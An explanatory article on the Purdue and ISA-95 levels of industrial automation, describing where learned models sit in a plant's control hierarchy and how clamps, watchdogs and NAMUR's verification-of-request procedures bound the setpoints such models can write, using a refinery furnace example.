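# Where machine learning sits in the levels of industrial automation

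## The automation levels and how a command reaches the machinery

Industrial automation is the use of instruments, computers and networks to run physical processes such as refining oil, rolling steel or treating water. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control the equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the company's office systems. They usually describe OT and the office systems together as a stack of numbered levels, with the physical process at the bottom and business planning at the top. Measurements travel up the stack, while plans and commands travel down it, changing form on the way, until a command moves a valve or a motor.

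Learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or from trial and error rather than from rules an engineer wrote, are now used at several of these levels. Some only report what they find, while others write values that machinery or another controller acts on. The changes such a model could make, good or bad, depend on the level at which it writes and on what lies between it and the equipment.

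### Where the levels come from

The numbering goes back to a committee at Purdue University, which Rathwell's *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM ?* identifies as the CIM Reference Model Committee of the International Purdue Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems. Theodore Williams, an engineering professor at Purdue, edited the committee's report in May 1988, and the Instrument Society of America published it as a book in October 1989. Williams's team then made the model part of a larger scheme, the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA), which appeared in 1992, and this is why many accounts date "the Purdue model" to the early 1990s.

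Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) joins a plant's information systems with its control systems. The CIM Reference Model Committee's *Why a CIM Reference Model?*, the first chapter of the report, gives the main goal as cheaper operation or higher throughput. The committee wanted to link process data with business data on one plant-wide network and to avoid "islands of automation", machines with their own computers that could not exchange data with anything else. It meant the model to be descriptive, listing the tasks that any plant has to carry out, whatever it makes.

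The Instrument Society of America, now the International Society of Automation (ISA), made the hierarchy into a standard, ISA-95. A late draft (ISA, 1999) still listed Williams among the names at the front. The society approved the first edition, *Enterprise-Control System Integration* (ISA, 2000), on 15 May 2000. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the same standard as IEC 62264. *Enterprise-control system integration* (IEC, 2013) takes its levels from the hierarchical form of the Purdue model but has a narrower scope. It describes Level 3, where people and software manage production, and the information that passes between Level 3 and the business systems at Level 4. It covers the link from Level 3 down to Level 2 only briefly, so readers who want to know how a command reaches a valve have to go back to the Purdue documents.

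ISA (2025) announced the current edition of Part 1, ANSI/ISA-95.00.01-2025, on 10 April 2025 as an update to the 2010 version. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists modest changes: a redrawn figure that marks the boundary between business and plant more clearly, matching edits to the text, and some clauses moved to an annex. None of the listed changes renumbers the levels.

Security specialists adopted the Purdue model because it shows where defences can go. Mathezer, in *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out that nobody intended it as a guide to cybersecurity. Practitioners put a buffer network, called a "demilitarised zone" or DMZ, between Levels 3 and 4, with firewalls that handle all traffic between office and plant so that neither side connects directly to the other. They also use a Level 5 for corporate networks,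 although IEC's definitions stop at Level 4. Williams, Rathwell and Li (1996), in *A Handbook on Master Planning and Implementation for Enterprise Integration Programs*, had already included a Level 5 for companies with several plants, where head office assigns production among them.

Specialists disagree about whether the stack still describes real plants. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of office and plant networks had made the model obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was "probably dead" but defended the layering of functions. Mustard sides with Langill in *Excerpt #2*, adapted from his book on industrial cybersecurity. He argues that the levels are functions, so moving a stock-tracking program to a cloud server doesn't change its level, and a sensor can send readings directly to a Level 3 program without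 breaking the model. His reading is more useful for learned models because they may run on computers anywhere, but it doesn't address how well a particular plant has secured the connection.

### Levels 0 to 5

IEC defines Levels 0 to 4 in a line each, and Mathezer lists the equipment at all six. For time scales, the trade magazine Automation World covers Levels 3 and 4, and Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, cover the faster layers beneath. Together they give roughly this picture:

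| Level | Function | Typical equipment | Decision | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Company-wide management | Corporate servers for email, staff and customer records | Which plant makes what | Company planning cycles |
| 4 | Business planning for a site | Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, office computers | What to make, how much and by when | Months down to shifts |
| 3 | Manufacturing operations | Manufacturing execution system (MES), site-wide databases and alarm servers | Which unit does which job, and in what order | Shifts down to seconds |
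| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator screens, supervisory software | What targets the local controllers should hold | About a minute to an hour |
| 1 | Local control | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), process controllers | How far to move each valve or motor | About a second, often less |
| 0 | The physical process and its field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, furnaces | None; the equipment responds physically | Continuous |

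A PLC is a rugged computer that runs its control logic in a timed cycle. Large process plants more often use a distributed control system (DCS), which combines many controllers with the operators' screens and so covers Levels 1 and 2. Operators of pipelines and water networks use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor and command local controllers over long distances. At higher levels, an MES schedules, dispatches and records production, and an ERP system manages orders, stock, purchasing and accounts.

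In Williams and colleagues' tables of duties, Levels 3 and 4 schedule production but take no control actions, while Levels 1 and 2 handle control but no scheduling. Level 2 optimises the units beneath it, but only within the schedule it receives from above, and both it and Level 1 must respond to emergencies on their own. The handbook also describes the computer as an enforcer, which checks that nobody has left a controller on manual and that the best targets stay in force. The editors concede that a skilled and attentive operator could often have done as much, but the computer made these checks without lapses over the long run.

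The levels also form a pyramid. In the handbook's drawing of a petrochemical plant, one overall scheduling system sits above three areas, each area contains several units, such as crude distillation or cracking, and each unit contains columns and reactors with their own controls. Industries differ most at the lower levels. A distillation column and a car assembly line need quite different control at Level 1 and different mathematical models at Level 2, but the handbook's editors say scheduling software should be much the same for both.

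Sources differ on where one level ends and the next begins. The Purdue handbook places actuators, the devices that move valves and other equipment, in Level 0, and sensor readings and commands to actuators in Level 1. Control Global's *ISA95 “Levels” for Enterprise Integration* (2008) places the sensors and actuators themselves in Level 1 and real-time control in Level 2. Mathezer keeps all field devices at Level 0 and the controllers at Level 1. His version is the easiest to apply because it separates everything attached to the pipework from everything that computes a command. The number of levels is also a convention. The recent ANSI/ISA-112 standard for SCADA systems has eleven layers, according to All About Industries' *New ISA-112 Standard SCADA Reference Architecture with 11-Layer Model for Automation*.

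### Why a hierarchy

Mustard reports the reasons Williams gave in the 1992 guide for using levels. Levels divide a large problem into smaller ones. They limit the scope of responsibility and authority, so a program in charge of one unit cannot control the next. They also separate long-term planning from fast response. Lower levels plan over shorter periods and must respond faster. A monthly plan can be delayed an hour to get better data, but a controller holding a flame steady cannot wait that long.

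Qin and Badgwell's figure of a typical processing plant shows how often each layer of control runs. Basic controllers run every second. Above them, constraint control runs every minute and moves a unit from one operating point to another while keeping it within its limits as far as possible. An optimiser for each unit runs every hour, and one for the whole plant runs every day. Each layer's output becomes the target for the layer below.

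These layers have no Purdue numbers. The one-second layer is clearly Level 1 and the next two fit Level 2, but a plant-wide optimiser that computes operating settings once a day straddles Levels 3 and 4, where Williams and colleagues allowed no control. Control engineers have also used other numbering schemes. Qin and Badgwell cite one from 1978 by Jacques Richalet and colleagues, in which Level 0 is basic valve control, Level 1 is the coordinated control of several variables, and Level 2 is the optimisation of targets. Most people using Purdue numbers would place that coordinated control at Level 2.

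### Setpoints, PID control and cascade

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. In a hypothetical refinery furnace, oil flows through tubes past a gas flame and should leave at 350 °C, a target called the setpoint. Every second, a controller compares the measured outlet temperature with the setpoint and computes its controller output, the signal that sets how far the fuel valve opens. Some texts call this signal the manipulated variable. A supervisory program may change the setpoint once a minute, within limits the plant's engineers have set. A planner in the office decides how much oil the furnace heats each day.

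The usual rule for computing the output is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Write *e* for the error, the setpoint minus the measurement. Then

change in output = Kp × *e* + Ki × (*e* accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

where the three K values are constants that an engineer tunes for the equipment. Suppose the fuel valve is 40% open and the outlet is on target when colder oil arrives. A little later the outlet is at 347 °C, so the error is 3 °C. The error has added up to 120 degree-seconds since the cold oil came in, and it is still growing by 0.1 °C a second. With Kp at 1.5, Ki at 0.01 and Kd at 5, the three terms come to 4.5, 1.2 and 0.5 percentage points, and the controller opens the valve to 46.2%.

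The proportional term reacts to the present error. On its own, it would leave the furnace permanently a little too cold, because it supplies extra fuel only while there is an error. The integral term keeps adjusting the fuel until the error is gone, and the derivative term responds to the trend and damps the swings. The formula doesn't include the price of fuel or the value of the product. Those affect the choice of setpoint, which is where Richalet and colleagues, as Qin and Badgwell recount, argued the profit comes from. A steadier temperature earns little by itself, but it lets the operators move the setpoint closer to a limit without crossing it.

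A controller can also set the target for another controller, which engineers call cascade control. The furnace could have a second controller for the flow of fuel gas. Instead of moving the valve itself, the temperature controller would then give the flow controller a setpoint, say 2.1 tonnes of gas an hour, and the flow controller would move the valve to deliver that amount. If the gas pressure dropped, the flow controller would restore the flow within seconds, before the oil cooled.

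In cascade control, the same number is one controller's output and the next controller's setpoint. A claim that software "writes setpoints" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which controller receives them and how many more controllers are between that one and the valve.

### One order, from the plan to the valve

When a customer orders more diesel, the planner at Level 4 raises the furnace's throughput in the ERP system from 4,800 to 5,040 tonnes of oil a day. The command at this level is a quantity and a date. At Level 3 the scheduling software and the shift supervisor turn it into a job that specifies which tank to draw from, a 06:00 start and a rate of 210 tonnes an hour by 08:00. At Level 2 an operator raises the setpoint of the oil-flow controller in steps from 200 to 210 tonnes an hour, while the supervisory program checks once a minute whether 350 °C is still the right outlet temperature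 and in this example leaves it unchanged.

At Level 1, the oil-flow controller opens the oil valve. More oil now passes the same flame, so the outlet begins to cool. The temperature controller detects the error and opens the fuel valve until the outlet is back at 350 °C. Five per cent more oil needs about five per cent more heat, so if the fuel flow is proportional to the valve opening, the valve settles near 42%, up from 40%. The controller reaches this setting without anyone in the office choosing it, and the planner may not know that the furnace has a fuel valve. At Level 0, the actuator moves the valve and the flame grows.

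Williams and colleagues show the same sequence in their block diagrams. The order book and management decisions enter at Level 4, production schedules pass down to Level 3 and then Level 2, Level 2 sends setpoints to Level 1, and Level 1 adjusts the actuators. Newer plants can shorten this route. Mustard notes that operators traditionally entered setpoints at a local or supervisory console, but better communications now let business software work out the best setpoints. He insists that the feedback loop must still stay where it is, at least in a plant built to survive failures.

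Mustard's test for such a plant is that each level can run without the ones above it. If the planner's system goes down, the furnace keeps following the last schedule. If the supervisory program stops, the controller keeps holding 350 °C. If the controller fails, the furnace must either run safely without it or shut down. Mustard states this design rule because he has seen architectures that break it. He writes that misunderstandings of the hierarchy have produced plants that cannot keep running when they lose a wide-area network or a supervisory console.

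### Kinds of learned model

The oldest learned models in this setting are simple fitted ones. Qin and Badgwell describe how Richalet and colleagues, in work first presented in 1976, predicted a plant's output as a weighted sum of its past inputs. For the furnace, that would mean estimating the outlet temperature from a weighted sum of the fuel-valve positions over the last several minutes. Engineers run a test on the plant and record the response, and an algorithm picks the weights that reproduce it best. They use test data because process units differ so much that deriving a model of each from physics and chemistry is rarely worth the cost. Model predictive control, which uses a process model to plan several moves ahead, grew out of this work. By the definition of learned models used here, industry has used them for control for about fifty years.

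A neural network is a fitted model with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, which lets the network represent relationships that a single weighted sum cannot. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error on recorded examples. A network could learn from the furnace's records how outlet temperature depends on oil flow, fuel flow and the dirt inside the tubes, and how these interact. However, an engineer can seldom tell from the weights why the network gave a particular answer, and its answers may be badly wrong in conditions that the records do not cover.

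Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that takes in the current measurements and returns an action. The policy is usually a neural network. The designers write a reward rather than supplying the correct action for each case. The reward might include a penalty for every degree away from 350 °C and a smaller one for fuel burned. The training program tries out actions and adjusts the policy towards those that bring more reward over time. Because early attempts are often poor, much of this trial and error takes place in a simulator. If the reward leaves out wear on the fuel valve, training may well produce a policy that controls the temperature accurately but moves the valve far too often.

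Language models are large neural networks trained on great quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. They output text, including program code. That text can affect the furnace only through a person who reads it and acts on it, or through software that converts it into a function call, such as a change of setpoint. A large model can take seconds or longer to answer, and the delay varies, so it is poorly suited to controlling a valve that needs a new position every second. It has ample time to adjust a setpoint that may change once a minute.

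## What places a learned model at one level rather than another

A neural network that revises a refinery furnace's temperature setpoint only once a minute has time to run almost anywhere. If the refinery runs it on a rented cloud server in another country, an engineer could defend placing it at any of three levels. Its task, choosing targets for local controllers, belongs to Level 2. The server is outside the plant, so security staff would probably place it at Level 5 or above. The controller that receives the new setpoint is at Level 1.

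A learned model can be placed at different levels depending on which of four properties is considered. Its function is the task it performs in running the plant. Its host is the computer that runs it. Its network zone is the section of the network, usually behind a firewall, that the host connects to. Its output destination is the device or program that acts on the value it produces.

IEC defines Levels 1 to 4 by function alone. The standard has separate hierarchies for equipment, one by role (site, area, work centre) and one by physical asset, so it separates the task from the machine that does it. Other texts mix the two. ISA says on its page for the standard that the Purdue model describes "network segmentation", and Mathezer's SANS introduction calls the levels "network levels".

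### Which property decides authority

A model's write authority, meaning permission and a working connection to change a value that equipment will act on, depends most on where its output goes. Two models could run on the same DCS computer, in the same network zone, with one sending a furnace's temperature controller a setpoint of 352 °C and the other replacing such a controller and sending the fuel valve a position of 46%. If the setpoint model sends 400 °C, the controller can reject any target above the engineers' limit, and it continues to correct for cold oil. If the valve model is wrong, the flame changes within seconds and no controller beneath it corrects the error. Moving the setpoint model to the cloud would not change its authority over the furnace, provided it still wrote to the same controller under the same limits.

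A model's function is a less reliable guide, because its connection may allow it to do more than it is meant to. Engineers might give the furnace optimiser an account that can write to every setpoint in the DCS because that is quicker to set up. Its function would still be to optimise one furnace's temperature, but a software fault or an intruder could then change setpoints across the plant. The destination has to include every device that would accept the model's writes, even those the model isn't meant to write to.

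A model's function is still the best guide to how fast it must respond and what has to keep working when it stops. Mustard gives the example of a plant that must log certain data for a regulator and faces fines if the record has gaps. Designers who think in terms of function put some of the logging at Level 1, so the record survives the loss of the SCADA server or the link to it.

The computer that runs a model determines the delay and the available computing power. In *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models*, Schindler, Binder and colleagues (2025) warn that even slight delays, or variation in delay, can damage machines or endanger people, and that the small computers near the equipment can run only modest models.

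A model's network zone affects how easily an outsider could take it over, while the destination determines what the outsider could then change. Mathezer writes that devices lower in the stack have more access to critical processes and fewer protections of their own, so they depend on the defences around them. He adds that most attackers who come from the business network first enter the control network at Level 3.

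### Cases that split the four properties

| Case | Function | Host | Network zone | What acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace optimiser in the cloud | Level 2 | Rented server off site | Outside the company | Temperature controller, Level 1 |
| Valve-moving model inside a DCS | Level 1 | DCS controller | Control network | Fuel valve, Level 0 |
| Valve-moving model trained at head office | Level 1 | Small computer beside the controller | Control network | Fuel valve, Level 0 |
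| Pump monitoring through an edge computer | Level 3 | Computer beside the pump, plus a cloud server | Control network and cloud | Maintenance planner; no equipment |

The cloud optimiser needs a way to send setpoints into the plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), favours designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI system no standing access back in. A program inside the plant can still fetch the setpoint from a server in the buffer network, which resembles Mathezer's advice to push in one direction and pull in the other. This gives an intruder fewer ways in, but it doesn't reduce the optimiser's authority if the local program passes on whatever number it finds.

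A distributed control system (DCS) is hard to assign to one level because it covers both local control and supervision. Schindler and colleagues list it at Level 1 and CISA at Level 2, while Mathezer mentions DCS equipment at Levels 0, 1 and 2. Knowing that a model runs in the DCS is therefore not enough to tell whether it moves a valve or suggests a target.

Learned models can also allow a function to run on smaller hardware. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes training a model to imitate a control law that takes too much computing to run on embedded hardware. A model predictive controller that needs a server could be replaced by a small neural network on a device beside the furnace. The network would do the same coordinating task and send setpoints to the same controllers, but someone classifying it by its hardware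 would place it a level lower.

An edge computer processes data near the equipment. It may read a pump's vibration sensor and send the results directly to a cloud service, skipping every level in between. Mustard accepts this shortcut for monitoring. If data only flows outwards, the service has no write authority, however many levels the connection crosses. A return connection that let the service command the pump's motor would give it that authority, and its commands would skip the controllers that normally check them.

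### One number, several meanings

People who agree to classify by function may still number the levels differently. The 1978 scheme of Richalet and colleagues, which Qin and Badgwell report, puts the furnace's setpoint optimiser at the same level as the Purdue numbering does, but puts the control beneath it one level lower than Purdue does. Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?*, like the magazine's 2008 article, puts field devices at Level 1 and control at Level 2, and it adds a "Level 5+" for clouds outside the company. The furnace's PID loop is therefore at Level 0, 1 or 2, depending on the scheme.

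A product advertised as "Level 1 AI" could do different jobs depending on whose numbering the supplier uses. Under Purdue numbering as Mathezer applies it, the product may control a valve. Under Richalet's, it coordinates several controllers, and under Control Global's, it could be a sensor that issues no commands. The ISA-112 committee labelled its layers with letters to avoid confusion with the Purdue levels, as its co-chair, Nasby, explains in *ISA112 Supporting SCADA System Reliability*.

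### Where models are trained and who can replace them

Unlike a valve controller's fixed formula, a learned model also goes through a cycle of data collection, training, installation, monitoring and retraining. Software engineers call the management of this cycle machine-learning operations, or MLOps. Schindler and colleagues tried to fit the cycle into ISA-95 and found that many phases could go at several levels or at all of them. Training, for instance, might take place on the shop floor or at head office. They concluded that this ambiguity makes it hard to divide responsibility clearly, and turned to RAMI 4.0, a German-developed reference model for networked factories. RAMI 4.0 adds two dimensions to the hierarchy, one for the stage in a product's life and one for the kind of information or service involved.

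Their assignments along the hierarchy are as follows:

| Phase | Place in the RAMI 4.0 hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Field and control devices |
| Development and training | Station or enterprise |
| Deployment | Field device, control device or enterprise |
| Running the model in production | Anywhere from field device to enterprise |
| Monitoring | Anywhere from field device to enterprise |

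Training belongs at a high level because it needs large computers and should stay away from critical control. The trained model runs at a low level when the process can't tolerate a delay. But the last two rows are nearly as vague as the ISA-95 version, so the added dimensions help record what stage a model has reached but don't determine where it runs.

Schindler and colleagues tried the scheme on a test installation with three injection-moulding machines, four robot arms and a conveyor belt, where PLCs control simulated processes. A central server gathers the PLCs' readings, a cluster of graphics processors trains models on them, and a registry tracks the models' versions and lets engineers install one on an edge device. The test shows that the parts can fit together, but it doesn't measure whether the mapping makes responsibilities clearer in a working factory.

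The model registry matters for authority because a model's weights determine how it responds to each reading. If head office retrains the furnace's valve model every month and sends the new weights to the plant, a new set could open the valve further at every temperature. Yet nobody at head office has a login for the valve, so a list of people with write permission wouldn't include them. The model sits at Level 1, but the people who decide how it behaves sit at Level 4 or 5, or at a supplier.

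Himmel and colleagues place a separate training system, which they call the machine-learning oracle, beside their stack of scheduling, economic optimisation, supervisory control and basic control. It takes data from the plant and supplies models or complete control laws to every control layer. Training can happen before the controller starts, between runs, or while it is running. In a batch process, which makes one lot at a time, engineers can update the model after each batch. When training continues during operation, the weights change without anyone approving a version, and control over the model's behaviour passes to whoever chose the training method and to anyone who can alter the data. CISA lists poisoned data, deliberate or accidental, among the risks, so someone with access only to sensor records might shape the weights.

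Control through the weights is limited by how often the plant accepts updates, and any fixed limit on the valve's position still applies to the new version. Schindler and colleagues point out that plants running around the clock can't use the rolling updates common in office software, and propose fitting model changes into existing maintenance work. That gives engineers a chance to test new weights before installing them, though less of one when the model arrives inside a supplier's product. According to CISA, some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It tells owners to ask suppliers where they host their models and whether the product can run without a constant connection, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off themselves.

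### Whether the cloud has made the levels obsolete

*Benefits of Adopting Secure Access Service Edge for Operational Technology Security*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes companies whose control networks and office networks each connect directly to the cloud, for both monitoring and control. The plant in such a company no longer depends on the office network above it to reach the outside, and ISACA concludes that the six-level model "becomes obsolete". OT Security Notes' *Purdue Model Limitations* (2026) lists other assumptions that no longer hold, including physically separate networks, fixed boundaries and traffic that moves only between neighbouring levels.

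Vatsal Shah, quoted in Automation World's *Is the Purdue Model Still Relevant?* (2020), makes a milder version of the argument. He says sensor data now goes directly from Level 0 to the cloud, which violates the model's separation of networks. He would still use the model to divide up networks, but would add a software layer to manage these direct connections. Shah runs Litmus, which sells edge-computing software, so he has a commercial interest in that solution.

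Defenders answer, as Mustard does, that these changes move the hosts but not the functions. He adds that a cloud diagram that critics offer to replace the Purdue model mixes functions, such as machine operations, with hardware, such as network switches. In Control Global's *IIoT, cloud computing changing control system architectures* (2018), Ian Verhappen expects the hardware above the sensors to shrink to some cloud services and a couple of virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers). He argues that this could make a model based on functions more important. Monchinski, who chairs the ISA-95 committee, concedes more to the critics. In *The ISA-95 Part 1 Update* (2025), he calls the levels "logical spheres" around systems that exchange data, and says the standard doesn't need them in any particular order of subordination.

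The defenders are right about the standard, since IEC's wording supports them. But ISACA's complaint concerns connections, which the defenders' reply barely addresses. A new link from the cloud to a controller leaves every function where it was but still lets someone outside the plant change a setpoint. Monchinski's looser reading also suits data better than commands. A sensor reading can go to any program that needs it, whereas Mustard's rule that a plant must keep running when it loses the levels above requires an order among the levels.

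A learned model is harder to place at one level than software moved to the cloud, because it can merge functions as well as change hosts. Himmel and colleagues note that a trained model can replace the economic optimiser or the predictive controller below it. A single policy could also read fuel prices and oil temperatures and set the fuel valve directly. It would do the work of Levels 1 and 2 in one step, leaving no temperature setpoint between them for an engineer to limit.

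## Reports, recommendations and commands

A supplier might advertise a model that "optimises" a refinery furnace. The word could describe a program that charts fuel use, suggests a new outlet temperature to the operator, or moves the fuel valve itself. All three programs could have the same inputs and even the same weights. They differ in how much a person or another controller still has to do before the furnace changes, and a six-grade scale describes that difference.

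### Six grades of authority

| Grade | What the furnace model does | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Estimates each day how dirty the tubes are | The estimate stays in a file or on a screen until someone looks |
| Alarm | Warns that the outlet is cooling unusually fast | The warning joins the alarm list, and an operator must acknowledge it |
| Recommendation | Displays "raise outlet setpoint to 352 °C" | The message names a variable and a value, and the operator types the number in |
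| Write after human approval | Displays the same message with an "accept" button | The program's own account makes the change, after a person's click |
| Closed-loop setpoint write | Sends 352 °C to the temperature controller | The setpoint changes without a click |
| Direct controller output | Sends 46% to the fuel valve | The value goes to an actuator, with no process controller in between |

A program first gets write authority when it can change a setpoint after an operator approves. The operator may hardly notice the difference from a recommendation, since she reads the same message and makes the same decision. But the program now has an account that can change the setpoint, and a software fault or an intruder could change it through that account without her approval. If the program can only make recommendations, a wrong number takes effect only if the operator enters it herself.

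The simplest way to tell an approved write from a closed loop is to check whether the software still acts when the operator leaves the room. Software that applies its suggestion after five minutes unless somebody objects runs in closed loop, even if the screen has a "reject" button. Frequent approvals also make the distinction less clear. A model that proposes a setpoint every minute requires 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and an operator with other work would probably end up accepting them unread.

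Reports and alarms can still change the plant through the people who act on them. In its guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA gives the fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which could lead staff to replace equipment too early. CISA also warns that false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, leading to further mistakes. An alarm that closes a fuel valve by itself is a command, even if the supplier calls it something else.

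Soft sensors, which estimate a quantity from other measurements, are harder to grade. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, counts them among applications "without direct process impact". That is true of an estimate shown on a screen, but an estimate can also feed a controller. If the furnace's temperature controller used an estimate that was 3 °C too low in place of a thermometer reading, it would add fuel until the estimate reached 350 °C, and the oil would leave at 353 °C. This would have the same effect as raising the setpoint by 3 °C, and a limit on the setpoint wouldn't prevent it.

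A plant can also move a model up the scale after installing it. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, first used its model for advice and later ran it in closed loop.

### What bounds a write

Control systems had ways to limit what an outside program could do long before anyone connected a neural network to one. The most basic is the controller's mode. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve position and the PID calculation has no effect. In automatic mode, the controller works towards a setpoint the operator has entered. In cascade mode, the setpoint comes from another controller or, in many systems, from a remote program. Some systems also have a mode in which the remote program sets the output directly. A model's setpoints therefore reach the furnace only while the temperature controller is in cascade mode and taking its setpoint from the remote program, and an operator can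 end the model's control by switching to automatic.

NAMUR's recommendation NE 194, dated 7 November 2024, describes a standard interface for such programs. It covers model predictive controllers, optimisers and soft sensors that run outside the basic control system, which engineers call advanced process control. Most of its elements concern what passes through the interface, so they would work as well for a neural network as for an older fitted model.

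NAMUR starts with a state machine that governs how the outside program switches on and off. A state machine is a fixed set of operating states with rules for moving between them. For the furnace, the rules might require valid sensor readings and a first setpoint equal to the current one, so that the setpoint doesn't jump at the handover.

The interface also checks the data that the program receives and the values that it sends back. Engineers can configure three kinds of limit:

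- **Limit values** are the highest and lowest acceptable numbers. On a setpoint, engineers call them clamps. Depending on the settings, the control system trims an excessive request to the clamp or refuses it.
- **Gradients** restrict how fast a value may change.
- **Freeze times** presumably set how long a value may stay exactly the same before the system treats it as stuck. A thermometer that has read 350.0 °C for an hour may have failed, and a model relying on it would see nothing wrong.

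A watchdog checks whether the program is still available. The program commonly sends a heartbeat, such as a counter that goes up every few seconds, and the control system raises an alarm or disconnects the program if the counter stops. The heartbeat shows only that the program is running, so the counter can keep rising even when the model's predictions no longer match the furnace.

Engineers also have to decide in advance what happens when the program stops. The temperature controller could hold the last setpoint it received or return to a standard one. Holding the last value avoids a jump but may preserve a mistake. A sudden return to 350 °C could upset the furnace, so many engineers would bring the setpoint back gradually. Either way, conventional control continues, which meets Mustard's test that each level can run without the ones above it. NAMUR also includes partial operation. An operator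 might take back control of the oil flow and leave the temperature to the model. The model must then treat the flow as something it cannot adjust, or its plans will rely on changes that never happen.

### The furnace limits in numbers

Suppose the engineers clamp the furnace's outlet setpoint at 345 and 355 °C, and let the model change it by at most 0.5 °C in each one-minute write. Starting from 350 °C, the model needs

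(355 − 350) ÷ 0.5 = 10 writes

to reach the upper clamp, and it can go no further. That gives an operator about ten minutes to notice the drift and switch the controller to automatic.

Without the limits, a faulty model could change the setpoint to 400 °C in one write. The controller's error would jump to 50 °C and, with the Kp of 1.5 used earlier, the proportional term alone would raise the valve command by 75 percentage points. The valve is at 40%, so it would open fully. A permitted step of 0.5 °C adds only 0.75 percentage points through the same term.

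The clamps also limit the lasting effect. If oil enters at 250 °C, heating it to 355 °C instead of 350 °C takes about 5% more heat, and the valve settles near 42%. A faulty or hijacked model could hold the valve there for weeks if nobody checked, wasting fuel. It could also swing the setpoint between the two clamps in 40-minute cycles, wearing out the equipment without exceeding any limit.

These limits work only if the move limit applies per minute as well as per write. Otherwise, a program writing every second could reach the clamp in ten seconds. The clamps must also be in the control system, where the model's account can't edit them. Even then, separate clamps don't rule out bad combinations. A setpoint of 355 °C might be harmless at normal oil flow but damaging at the lowest permitted flow, when the oil spends longer in the hot tubes.

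Clamping is less effective for a model that writes the valve position directly. Engineers could limit the valve to between 30% and 50%, but if 40% heats the oil by 100 °C, then 50% heats it by about 125 °C, and the oil leaves at 375 °C, 20 °C above the clamp on the setpoint. A fall in oil flow would raise the temperature further. Because the valve limit restricts only the fuel, engineers would need a separate check on the outlet temperature.

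### Checking requests from outside the control network

NE 194 covers programs that stay connected to the control system. NAMUR has also worked on optimisers that run elsewhere, perhaps in the cloud, and only occasionally need to change something. This work is part of the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), a design for adding newer software to a plant without rebuilding its controls.

NAMUR's announcement *NE 175 is newly published* (2020) introduces a second communication channel that carries data from the plant to a new domain for monitoring and optimisation. The channel doesn't affect the existing automation, so owners can add it to old plants. A later announcement, *NE 177 is newly published* (2021), adds three security zones: core process control, monitoring and optimisation on the premises, and the same functions off the premises. A gateway lets data flow out of core control but not back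 in. A model outside core control can therefore report, raise alarms in its own domain and make recommendations, but it can't write to core control.

Pakala and Diedrich (2025), in *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept*, describe NE 178 as the step from read-only access to write access. NAMUR dates this recommendation to 10 March 2025. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, it sets out how recommendations for action can return to core control "in a highly automated manner" without endangering the plant. NAMUR leaves the implementation open. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built a version with six steps. If a cloud optimiser asked for the furnace outlet to be 2 °C hotter, the steps would run as follows:

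1. **Authentication and authorisation.** The system checks who sent the request and whether that sender may change this quantity.
2. **Request verification.** A set of yes-or-no rules tests whether the request is complete, for instance whether it includes a description and a valid priority.
3. **Mapping.** The system translates "outlet temperature" into the plant's internal name for the setpoint. If the engineers haven't defined this kind of change, the request fails.
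4. **Propagation.** The request waits in a priority queue stored on disk, so a power cut doesn't erase it.
5. **Acceptance.** The system checks whether the plant is ready, including the equipment's operating mode, any active warnings and whether the required staff are present.
6. **Mapping verification.** The system works out the new value, 352 °C, compares it with the permitted range and writes it.

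A request that fails at any step goes no further, and one that affects several values changes all of them or none. The sender gets feedback on progress without learning how the plant's controls are laid out. The mapping step also gives the owner a definite list of what outsiders can change, which restricts them more tightly than an account with broad write permission would.

The rules can take account of the plant's state as well as the requested value. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024), which is based on the draft recommendation, uses a water tank as an example. An outside program requests that the inlet valve be closed permanently. The system rejects the request if the water level is already below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum, because the tank would have too little in reserve. A simple limit on the valve setting would have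 allowed the request.

Despite its name, the procedure runs without a human in the loop. Pakala and Diedrich report that the draft calls for plants to automate the acceptance step without human involvement. An operator may have to be on site but doesn't approve the change. An optimiser that uses this route therefore belongs with those that write setpoints in closed loop, although its changes go through more checks than most.

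Zhao and colleagues tested their system on an industrial PC connected to a modular laboratory plant. Of eight requests, the system accepted the one valid request, to set a stirring motor to 700 revolutions per minute, and executed none of the seven invalid ones, whose faults included a sender without permission, a missing description, an absent key employee and an out-of-range value. People entered the requests by hand because the cloud connection wasn't finished. The test confirms that each check works as designed, but it provides little evidence of how the system would withstand an attacker. No request satisfied every rule and was still a bad idea, which is the error a learned model with valid credentials is most likely to make. The design also exempts an optimiser running on the local device from the first step because it treats the optimiser as trusted.

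Industrial use appears to be at an early stage. Zhao and colleagues write that plants have not yet fully implemented the mechanism and most practical work is confined to proprietary products from companies such as ABB and Emerson. In its *Call for Experts* (2025), the industrial communications association PROFIBUS & PROFINET International invited specialists to join a new working group on the procedure, with registration open until 16 January 2026.

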